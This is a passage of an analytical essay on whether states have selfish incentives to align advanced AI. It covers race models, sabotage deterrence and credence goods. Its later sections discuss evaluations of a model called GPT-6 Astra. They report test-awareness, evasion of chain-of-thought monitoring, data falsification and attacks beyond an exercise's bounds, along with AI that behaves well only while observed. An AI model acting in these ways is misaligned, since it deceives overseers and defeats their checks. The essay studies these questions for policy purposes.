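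One state's care still reduces the chance of disaster when its rival is careless, unlike in a pure weakest-link good, where any effort beyond that of the least careful party is wasted. In this example, it reduces the chance by 12 percentage points, compared with 15 if there were no rival. But if the rival were 90% likely to lose control, the same care would reduce it by only 1.5 points. A state that believes its rival is very likely to lose control therefore has little selfish reason to be careful itself.

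More participants make the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues discuss the "unilateralist's curse", in which several parties can each act alone and the least cautious determines what happens to them all. This can occur even if they all mean well, because they will disagree about what is safe. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects presumably had no chance of building a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build one with widely available hardware, so the number of serious participants could grow.

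The weakest-link problem also affects the national estimates. Jones models a single decision-maker whose spending determines the risk. In his baseline case, optimal spending would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero if it could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. The United States could be in that position if most of the risk came from other countries' programmes that it could not influence.

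A state might be able to protect itself against a rival losing control of its AI by sharing its alignment methods with that rival. It would have to weigh this protection against the danger that the rival would then have a superintelligence that obeyed the rival's orders.

### Making the builder pay

Jones thinks that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities", and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. A government can do this to companies on its own territory, but nobody can tax a government. Other countries might still be able to make it bear some of the harm it causes them. If H is the harm to others and the state expects to pay a fraction r of it, the most it should pay for care becomes

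(p(fast) − p(careful)) × (V + L + r × H)

Even a small r can change the state's decision. It previously refused to pay 10 to reduce the risk from 5% to 1%. If it expected to pay 6% of the harm to others, the reduction would be worth 0.04 × (200 + 54), or just over 10, so the state would pay for it.

One way to make a state pay is through the law of state responsibility, which requires a state to make reparation for damage it wrongfully causes. States occasionally do pay for damage abroad. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. A treaty had already made states liable for damage their satellites cause on the ground, regardless of fault. AI has no comparable treaty, so victims would probably have to show that the builder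 had broken some duty, such as taking reasonable care not to harm its neighbours. If a private company had built the system, they would also have to show that the state was answerable for it.

Legal liability might make the builder of an AI bear some of the cost of a modest accident, but compensation cannot exceed what the builder is able to pay, and after a global catastrophe there might be no court and nobody left to sue. A powerful state can also usually refuse to let an international court hear a case against it. The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing for the fallout from Chernobyl.

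A country harmed by another state's AI can retaliate without going to court. If an American AI disabled China's power grid, Beijing might not believe it was an accident, and might respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or missiles. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to prevent its AI from harming China, but much less of one to prevent harm to countries that cannot retaliate.

A damaged reputation is a milder penalty. AI Impacts points to the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even when nuclear powers fought countries that had none. A government that broke it would badly damage its own reputation and might end the taboo. AI Impacts thinks a similar taboo could develop around superintelligence if every state capable of building it understood how much harm it could do. But after a global catastrophe, neither retaliation nor disgrace would do the builder much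 further harm, because it would already have lost nearly everything.

Other countries could also offer a reward for restraint. Stafford and Trager model a technology race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries with the laggard, who agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. Money wouldn't work as well, because the laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing, while the leader would stop making regular payments once the laggard could no longer catch up. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. But when the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too big nor too small. It also restrains only the laggard, so the leader might still lose control of its own AI.

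### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a way for other states to act before a catastrophe, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade its training runs, attack it openly with cyberweapons or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy and that AI superpowers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see what goes on inside them.

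*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such an arrangement may be the default. It gives several precedents, including the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It also distinguishes two motives for sabotage, the fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage and the fear that it will build a misaligned AI. The threat of sabotage alone might persuade states to avoid provocative projects.

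Foreigners who fear a misaligned AI could destroy the project before it hurt them, so the danger to them could become a loss for the builder. Whether this would encourage alignment depends on which projects they would sabotage. Suppose that rivals have a 50% chance of stopping a programme, which would leave the state with nothing. If they attack only fast programmes, the fast programme's expected value falls from 60 to 30 and the careful one's stays at 90. Care is then worth 60 to the state, twice as much as before. But if they attack both kinds, the values fall to 30 and 45, and care is worth only 15. Indiscriminate sabotage gives the state less reason to take care, because it may well lose the project anyway.

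Rivals have good reasons to treat careful and careless AI programmes alike. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state that successfully controls a highly capable AI also threatens the survival of its peers. Foreign spies would also struggle to tell the two kinds of programme apart, because even the builder may not know whether its AI is aligned. MAIM therefore seems better suited to stopping states from building superintelligence than to making them build it carefully. It could still help with alignment indirectly. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, giving researchers more time.

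Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues accept that leaders might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they saw a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. But by then the rival might be close to losing control of those systems, leaving little time for sabotage to prevent it.

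*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. States have strong reasons to deny rivals both. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses how the United States could use deterrence to protect its AI assets, for instance by announcing clear red lines while keeping its responses secret. This makes sense for the United States, but if it succeeded, the threat of foreign sabotage would no longer give Washington much reason to be careful. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

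## What racing does to the incentive

Without a rival, the careful programme was worth 90 to the state and the fast one 60. A rival changes the comparison because the careful programme takes longer, which makes the state more likely to lose the race. Suppose the state wins 60% of the time with the fast programme and 45% of the time with the careful one. The table shows the value of each programme depending on how bad it is to lose the race and to lose control.

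| Cost if the rival wins | Cost of losing control | Fast programme | Careful programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.60 × 60 − 0.40 × 50 = 16 | 0.45 × 90 − 0.55 × 50 = 13 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.60 × 60 − 0.40 × 20 = 28 | 0.45 × 90 − 0.55 × 20 = 29.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.60 × 40 − 0.40 × 50 = 4 | 0.45 × 85 − 0.55 × 50 = 10.75 |

The state now prefers the fast programme, because a victory by its rival would leave it 50 worse off. A careful victory is still worth 30 more than a fast one, and the state wins carefully 45% of the time, so this benefit adds 0.45 × 30, or 13.5, to the state's average payoff. But care also turns 15% of races from victories into defeats. In each of these, the state forgoes the 60 it would have gained from a fast victory and loses 50 from the rival's, which reduces its average payoff by 0.15 × 110, or 16.5.

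If the state loses only 20 when its rival wins, the expected loss from being careful falls to 0.15 × 80, or 12, and the state chooses the careful programme again. Its choice switches when the loss from a rival's victory is 30, so the same government might be careful when racing an ally and hurry when racing an enemy.

The state also switches back to care if the rival's victory is still worth −50 but losing control is worth −200. A careful victory is then worth 45 more than a fast one, which raises the expected benefit of care to 20.25. A fast victory is worth only 40, so the state gives up less when care makes it lose the race, and the expected loss from care falls to 13.5.

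A state that chooses speed still has a private motive to align its AI, and would pay for safety work that doesn't slow it down. Without a rival, it would have paid up to 30 to reduce the risk from 20% to 5%. In a race, it would pay up to 18 (0.6 × 30) for the same reduction if this caused no delay, because it benefits only if it wins. Racing therefore weakens the motive for all safety work, but most of all for testing and research that delay deployment.

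### How much safety a lead buys

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. In the model, several teams compete, each with a given capability. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, which guarantees disaster if it wins, and 1, which rules disaster out. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

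A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is their enmity. If e is 0.4, a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up. The formula comes from the runner-up's incentive to cut corners on safety. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking gives the runner-up a payoff of about s − Δ, and letting the leader win gives it (1 − e) × s. The runner-up prefers to overtake if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't go above that level without being overtaken.

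In the first row of the example, victory is worth 100 to the state, the rival's victory −50 and a disaster −100. Losing is therefore 150 worse than winning, and a disaster is 200 worse, so enmity is 150/200, or 0.75. If the leader's advantage is 0.3, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a disaster is worth −200 instead, enmity falls to 150/300, or 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In this model, a worse disaster makes the leader more careful, even though everyone would suffer from it.

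More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer together. If capabilities are spread randomly over a range, the average gap between the top two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams who know more about their positions may take more risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies this question for states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. It finds that states compete less when they learn their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. On balance, the race is less dangerous when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead makes victory very likely.

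That exception matters because people who want to race for superintelligence usually think a small lead would be decisive. Inspections that would reassure two states in an ordinary arms race could make a race for superintelligence more dangerous if they revealed that the states were level.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's behaviour affects safety more relative to the winner's. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so their formula is probably too optimistic for a world in which the loser's AI could also escape.

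### Safety improvements that increase the risk

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly, which is called risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analyse a race between states in which a state can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until it has learned to make it safer. They find that if states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even increase the risk.

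The second row of the example shows how this could happen. The state narrowly prefers the careful programme, which has a 5% chance of losing control. Now suppose researchers find a way to reduce the fast programme's risk from 20% to 15%, but the discovery doesn't help the careful one. A fast victory is now worth 70, so the fast programme is worth 0.60 × 70 − 0.40 × 20, or 34, and the state switches to it. The chance that the state wins and then loses control rises from about 2% to 9%. The discovery would reduce this chance despite the switch only if it brought the fast programme's risk below 4%.

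This doesn't show that alignment research is harmful. A state that was already using the fast programme would become safer. The danger is greatest when a technology is just risky enough to deter states, and a modest improvement in safety persuades them to use it.

Enmity also affects which side takes risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard usually leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, but a fairly capable laggard facing a bitter enemy will cut corners to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, so a close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one.

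### Whether both sides would rather hold back

So far we have assumed that the state builds something. It could also agree with its rival that neither will build superintelligence. Whether it would want to keep the agreement depends on what kind of game the two are playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The same problem kept Bob and Sally from paying for their radio station. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but races if it expects the other to race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

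With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The numbers are only illustrative, but when the gains from restraint are large, a state may need little trust in its rival to hold back. If the payoff from racing alone were 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

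Even a state that cares only about survival may race if it lacks this trust. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision without any change in American values.

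Whether the race is a trust dilemma depends on what a state would get by racing alone, which depends on how well it can control its AI. Suppose victory is worth 100 and losing control is worth −500. If the state has only the fast programme, with a 20% chance of losing control, building alone is worth 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 500, or −20, so it would prefer that neither side build. If it also has the careful programme, with a 5% chance of losing control, building alone is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500, or 70, so it would be tempted to break an agreement not to build. Better alignment could therefore turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

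Katzke and Futerman could reply that a controlled superintelligence would still be dangerous to its builder. They think a project to build one might provoke a war, and that success could end democracy at home. But a government that expected to control the AI might not mind the risk to democracy.

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the choice between restraint and racing. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), they find that two equally placed states are in a prisoner's dilemma until the harm they risk from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Beyond that point, mutual restraint becomes stable because neither state gains by abandoning it alone.

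Roussel and colleagues add a leader and a laggard. Each state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which removes the risk but slows it down. A state that pauses can still win. The model has four possible outcomes, which they call strategic worlds:

| World | What the states do | Cost of catastrophe at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6, if they are level |
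| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause | 1.6 to 8.9, if they are level |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect | Above 8.9, if they are level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 1.4 to 3.6, if the leader is well ahead |

The costs in the table are multiples of the value of a safe victory, calculated by putting one set of parameter values into the formulas. The calculation assumes that the winner takes everything and that a small advantage in capability greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In the last row, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. It still wins about 62% of the time when it pauses and the laggard races, so it can be careful and still be more likely to win than the laggard. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

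If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, a catastrophe need only be about 0.8 times as bad as victory is good for two evenly matched states to pause together. This supports the finding from the two-programme example that a state gives up less by being careful when it has less to fear from its rival.

Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The results should appeal to supporters of a ban, but they depend heavily on the assumption that a pause removes all the risk. If a pause only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, it would be much less attractive. The 15% figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

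### Whether a shared catastrophe cancels out

In these models, a state becomes more cautious if the catastrophe is bad enough. Tan reaches the opposite conclusion for a state deciding whether to deploy AGI.

Tan's two states compete for a system worth V. The leader deploys first, at a cost of I, and its system is aligned with probability π. The follower gets a share S of the benefits, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the system is misaligned, each state loses D. The payoffs are

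leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A state deploys if it would rather lead than follow. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same whether it leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

For example, suppose the system is worth 100, costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being aligned, while a catastrophe would cost 500 and the follower gets no benefits. Leading is worth 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, and following is worth −100, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. If a catastrophe cost 1,000, leading would be worth −130 and following −200, so leading would still be better by 70.

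In the example, the state deploys if the system is worth more than 12.5, but it expects to gain only if the system is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values, where the state deploys despite expecting to lose, the "suicide region". The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5.

A nuclear standoff is different because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. The more destructive the war would be, the more reluctant the country is to strike. In Tan's race, the follower gets no protection from waiting.

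The cancellation holds only if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys. It also requires the rival to deploy if the state doesn't, since otherwise the alternative to −30 would be 0. Tan justifies this by treating the race as already under way.

Once the two systems differ in safety, the size of the catastrophe matters again. With no benefits for the follower, leading is better than following by

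π(self) × V − I + (π(self) − π(rival)) × D

Tan emphasises that a state which thinks its own system is safer has an extra reason, called the "saviour premium", to deploy first. Such a state hurries more as its fear of a catastrophe grows. Both states may reason this way, although they can't both have the safer system. But under the formula, a state with the more dangerous system has a reason to let its rival deploy first, if its leaders are willing to admit that their system is more dangerous.

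The cancellation also concerns when to deploy, and has little bearing on how much to spend on safety beforehand. In the example, raising the chance of alignment from 80% to 90% increases the value of leading from −30 to 30, so the state should spend up to 60 to achieve it (0.10 × (100 + 500)). The same rule applies to a state with no rival, and it includes the state's entire loss from the catastrophe.

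In Tan's model, safety work takes time, and a rival may deploy first. Suppose waiting would give the state's system a 90% chance of being safe, while its rival's would stay at 80%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500, the state should wait when the chance of being overtaken is below 46%. If the loss is 1,000, that threshold rises to 61%.

So Tan's result doesn't always hold when a state's own effort makes its system safer. It does hold if waiting would bring no further safety, or if the rival is certain to deploy first and is no more dangerous. Tan leaves the choice of safety effort to later work. Tan's prediction that a smaller AI disaster wouldn't slow the race also seems too strong, because a state that learned from the disaster how much it had to lose might spend longer on safety.

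Part of the cost of a catastrophe can still cancel out, because the state could also suffer one if its rival wins. In the third row of the first example, doubling the cost of losing control left the cost of a rival's victory at 50. If the rival also had a 20% chance of losing control, and this would hurt the state just as much, the cost of its victory would rise to 70. The fast programme would then be worth −4 and the careful one −0.25, so the careful programme would still be better, but by 3.75 instead of 6.75. The careful programme makes a catastrophe less likely overall unless the rival has more than a 65% chance of losing control.

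The size of the danger also matters in a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), where two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hit both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports their finding that racing can go on forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. Firms in the model find it harder to keep to a safe pace if they can hide their capabilities.

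### The prize and the harm to others

A builder may go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it ignores the harm it would do to them. Gan separates these motives in a model of three AI companies. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A company that develops faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

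Faster research is more dangerous in the model because safety researchers have less time to learn before systems become more capable. Each company counts only its own third of the expected loss from its research, a problem Gan calls the hazard externality. A rule that set one pace for all three would be based on the whole loss. It would also remove the contest, since somebody wins the prize however fast they all go.

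Gan measures the two motives by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by at least 0.25 percentage points. The externality adds 0.5 points to this requirement, and the contest adds another 7.5. A racing company therefore refuses many delays that all three companies would accept together.

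| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| With the contest removed | 12% | about 10% |
| With the externality removed | 33% | about 8% |
| Under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

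The gap is the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. The order in which the two motives are removed matters because removing either one weakens the effect of the other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to any private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

These figures are a calibrated illustration, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and then sets the contest's strength to explain that share. When the assumed risk is lower, a weaker contest can explain the same speed, which is partly why the contest seems less important at 25%.

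Applying the results to states requires further assumptions. With two companies instead of three, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%, so a race between two states might be somewhat safer. But a state may fear subjection to its rival, which is worse than losing customers. Gan's contest would then understate the rivalry between states. If arriving early mattered twice as much for winning the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 81%.

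The row with the externality removed describes builders that give full weight to the harm their research does to others but still want to win. At the higher level of danger, they run a 33% risk of catastrophe, more than five times the risk under the common rule. If something similar is true of states, selfishness about foreign losses explains only part of the problem. A state could value foreign lives as much as its own citizens' and still race because it wanted to win.

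Gan also finds risk compensation, in which companies respond to safety requirements by going faster. In Gan's model, when every company has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy lead would give the country a margin for safety. On this view, racing hard at first would let it use up part of its lead later, if necessary, to get alignment right before deploying a superintelligence.

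The models give this some support. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, doubling the lead doubles the winner's safety level, up to the maximum. In the two-programme example, suppose the state is far enough ahead to win 90% of the time with the fast programme and 85% with the careful one. If the rival's victory counts as a loss of 50, the careful programme is worth 69 and the fast one 49. Being careful now lowers the state's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, so it has a strong selfish reason to be careful.

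Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival is unlikely to allow such a lead. If China understood that superintelligence would be decisive, it would try to steal the American research or attack the project before it succeeded. They see three ways to avoid an attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, which would be difficult for a project that needs so much energy and so many chips and researchers. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to give up.

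This reply is strongest when the lead is very large. A lead of a few months might be too small to provoke a war and still leave some time for safety work, especially if the rival didn't know exactly how far behind it was. But the leader might not know either. It would hurry unnecessarily if it underestimated its lead, and it could lose the race by being careful if it overestimated it.

A builder that slows down may also achieve little if the others continue. In Gan's model, suppose three companies racing at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one cuts its capability research from 50% to 10% of its computing power, it finishes about ten months later, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 68% because the other two can still cause one. If all three made the same cut, the chance would fall to 52%. A leader that used its superintelligence to stop its rivals could do better than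 by slowing down alone, but it would first have to control that superintelligence.

A lead of a few months also gives a state only a few months for research. Six months may be enough to find and fix the faults in a system that resembles its predecessor, but probably not if AI is progressing as fast as Katzke and Futerman think it must for a state to gain a decisive advantage.

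## Whether a state can tell that its AI is aligned

In the examples so far, the state knew that its fast programme had a 20% chance of losing control and its careful one a 5% chance. A real government would have to estimate these chances from how its AI behaves. An AI that will always obey and an AI that obeys only while someone is watching may behave identically until disobedience would do serious harm. A state that can't tell them apart will find it hard to fund the one that always obeys.

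### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists classify goods by when the buyer discovers their quality. Clothes are a search good, which the buyer can judge before buying, and wine is an experience good, which the buyer has to drink to judge. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. A driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether the garage needed to replace the gearbox. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry after paying the bill.

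*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that the term "credence good" covers two kinds of ignorance. A patient can usually tell whether he feels better, but not which treatment he needed. Someone who buys dolphin-friendly tuna knows what he wants, but can't tell from eating the fish whether he got it. Alignment is more like the tuna. A state knows that it wants an AI that will obey in a crisis, but years of good service in peacetime may not show whether it has one. Unlike the tuna buyer, the state could eventually find out, if a crisis came and the AI disobeyed.

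Everyday obedience is an experience good, since people soon notice when a chatbot ignores their instructions, but obedience in rare, dangerous situations looks like a credence good.

Buyers won't pay extra for quality they cannot see. Suppose two contractors offer planning systems to an army, and the systems perform equally well in every exercise. One contractor spent two more years on alignment and charges more. The army has only the contractor's word that the extra work achieved anything, so it may well buy the cheaper system. The careful contractor then has to spend less on alignment too, or lose the business.

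Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a paper that has not gone through peer review, model this problem for two AI companies. A reliable model is worth v more to users than an unreliable one, but it is slower, which costs them ℓ. The reliable company can buy an honest certificate, which only a fraction λ of users understand. On average, users therefore think the reliable model is better by

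λ × v − ℓ

If v is 10, ℓ is 3 and a fifth of users understand the certificate, the reliable model seems worse by 1, although it is better by 7. Zhang and colleagues find that both companies may sell the unreliable model even when society would be better off if one company sold the reliable model. A state has more expertise than the average user, but its experts have to convince the officials who decide what to buy.

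Developers who cannot earn money from hidden quality will spend more on the qualities that tests can show. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a related problem by assuming that alignment decays in proportion to the gap between what an AI can measure and optimise and what people can verify, unless enough safety work offsets the decay. This assumption reflects a reasonable fear that systems will improve fastest at the things people can't check.

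### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its new AI is misaligned. It has a test that 99% of aligned systems pass, but 60% of misaligned systems pass too, because they behave well when they are under observation. Out of 1,000 such systems, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 792 | 8 | 800 |
| Misaligned | 120 | 80 | 200 |
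| Total | 912 | 88 | 1,000 |

Of the 912 systems that pass, 120 are misaligned, so a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 20% to about 13%. A failure is much stronger evidence, since it raises the chance to 91%.

The test is still worth something. As in the two-programme example, suppose an AI under control is worth 100 and a loss of control −100, and that a misaligned system always escapes control if the state deploys it. Deploying without a test has an expected value of 60. If the state tests first and shelves any system that fails, the expected value is 0.792 × 100 − 0.12 × 100, or 67.2. The test is therefore worth 7.2 to the state. A perfect test would be worth 20, so the state has a selfish reason to fund research into better tests.

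Repeating the test would help if each result were independent. A second pass would lower the chance of misalignment from 13% to about 8%, and ten passes would lower it to about 0.2%. But a system that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. If the same misaligned systems pass every time, the chance stays at 13% however often the state repeats the test.

Suppose the state pays developers whose systems pass an alignment test. A developer could halve the share of its systems that are misaligned, or it could train the misaligned ones to pass more often without aligning them.

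| Developer's investment | Systems that pass | Misaligned among those that pass | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 13% | 67.2 |
| Misalignment falls from 20% to 10% | 95.1% | 6% | 83.1 |
| Misaligned systems pass 90% of the time | 97.2% | 19% | 61.2 |

Training that improves only the test results earns the developer more but leaves the state worse off. This can happen even when the developer is honest, because it may not know whether its training has removed faults or hidden them.

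Checking an AI's answers against known facts can also fail to expose a hostile AI. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who knows that 40% of a population needs medical treatment and asks an AI who these people are. The AI can point to the wrong 40% without contradicting anything the designer knows. Before learning whether the AI is friendly, the designer has to decide how much freedom and information to give it, and restrictions that limit a hostile AI also make a friendly one less useful.

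### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra can show

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it may be in a test. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the reruns and Sol's in 2.8%. The figure for the original work was 0.76%.

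In this simulation, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. Astra's advantage was slightly larger in the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, which is some evidence that Astra wasn't behaving well only for the test. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and this comparison can't exclude those cases.

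OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has not seen it hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so there may be limits to what it could conceal. But if the trend continues in later models, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less confident that its current monitoring could detect many forms of misbehaviour.

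This makes the fall in flags harder to interpret, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by judging the chain of thought. If the monitor were less than about 47% as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's, Astra would have behaved no better than Sol. OpenAI doesn't report a gap that large, and many of the flagged actions, such as changing a safeguard on live software, would be visible without the chain of thought. Astra probably behaves better than Sol, but how much better is uncertain.

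Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, given this awareness and the short testing period.

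The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI couldn't say how much these results revealed about Astra's real behaviour, because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. AISI also warned that its tests covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

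Evaluation awareness can therefore weaken the evidence from a failure as well as from a pass. If aligned systems failed the test in the example 20% of the time because they thought it was a game, a failure would imply a 33% chance of misalignment, not 91%.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a 2024 paper, advised developers not to rest the case for a system's safety mainly on the claim that it has no harmful goals, because there was little agreement on how to show this. It preferred arguments that the system can't do serious harm or that its developer could stop it from doing so. OpenAI relied more on alignment for its Astra model, calling it the main way to prevent harm. OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra, even though monitoring had become harder, because the model had greater respect for restrictions. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong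 post, objects that Astra could pass many of the published tests without being aligned. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in every setting.

### An experiment on dishonest sellers

Credence goods are common, and societies have found ways to trade them. Dulleck and colleagues compared several of these ways in a laboratory market with 936 students, who played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and didn't know which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and cured only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and cured both kinds. A cure was worth 10 to the buyer. Sellers posted their prices, learned what each buyer needed, and then chose what to provide and what to charge for. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6.

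A purely selfish seller would always provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, and a buyer who expected to get it would pay at most 3, since prices were whole numbers. That would leave the seller a profit of 1, less than the 1.6 for not trading, so in theory the market should collapse.

The experiment varied four conditions. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that was good enough. Under verifiability, the buyer could see which treatment he had received, and the seller could charge only for that one. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among all four sellers. In the table, efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

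| Conditions | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Serious problems treated too cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
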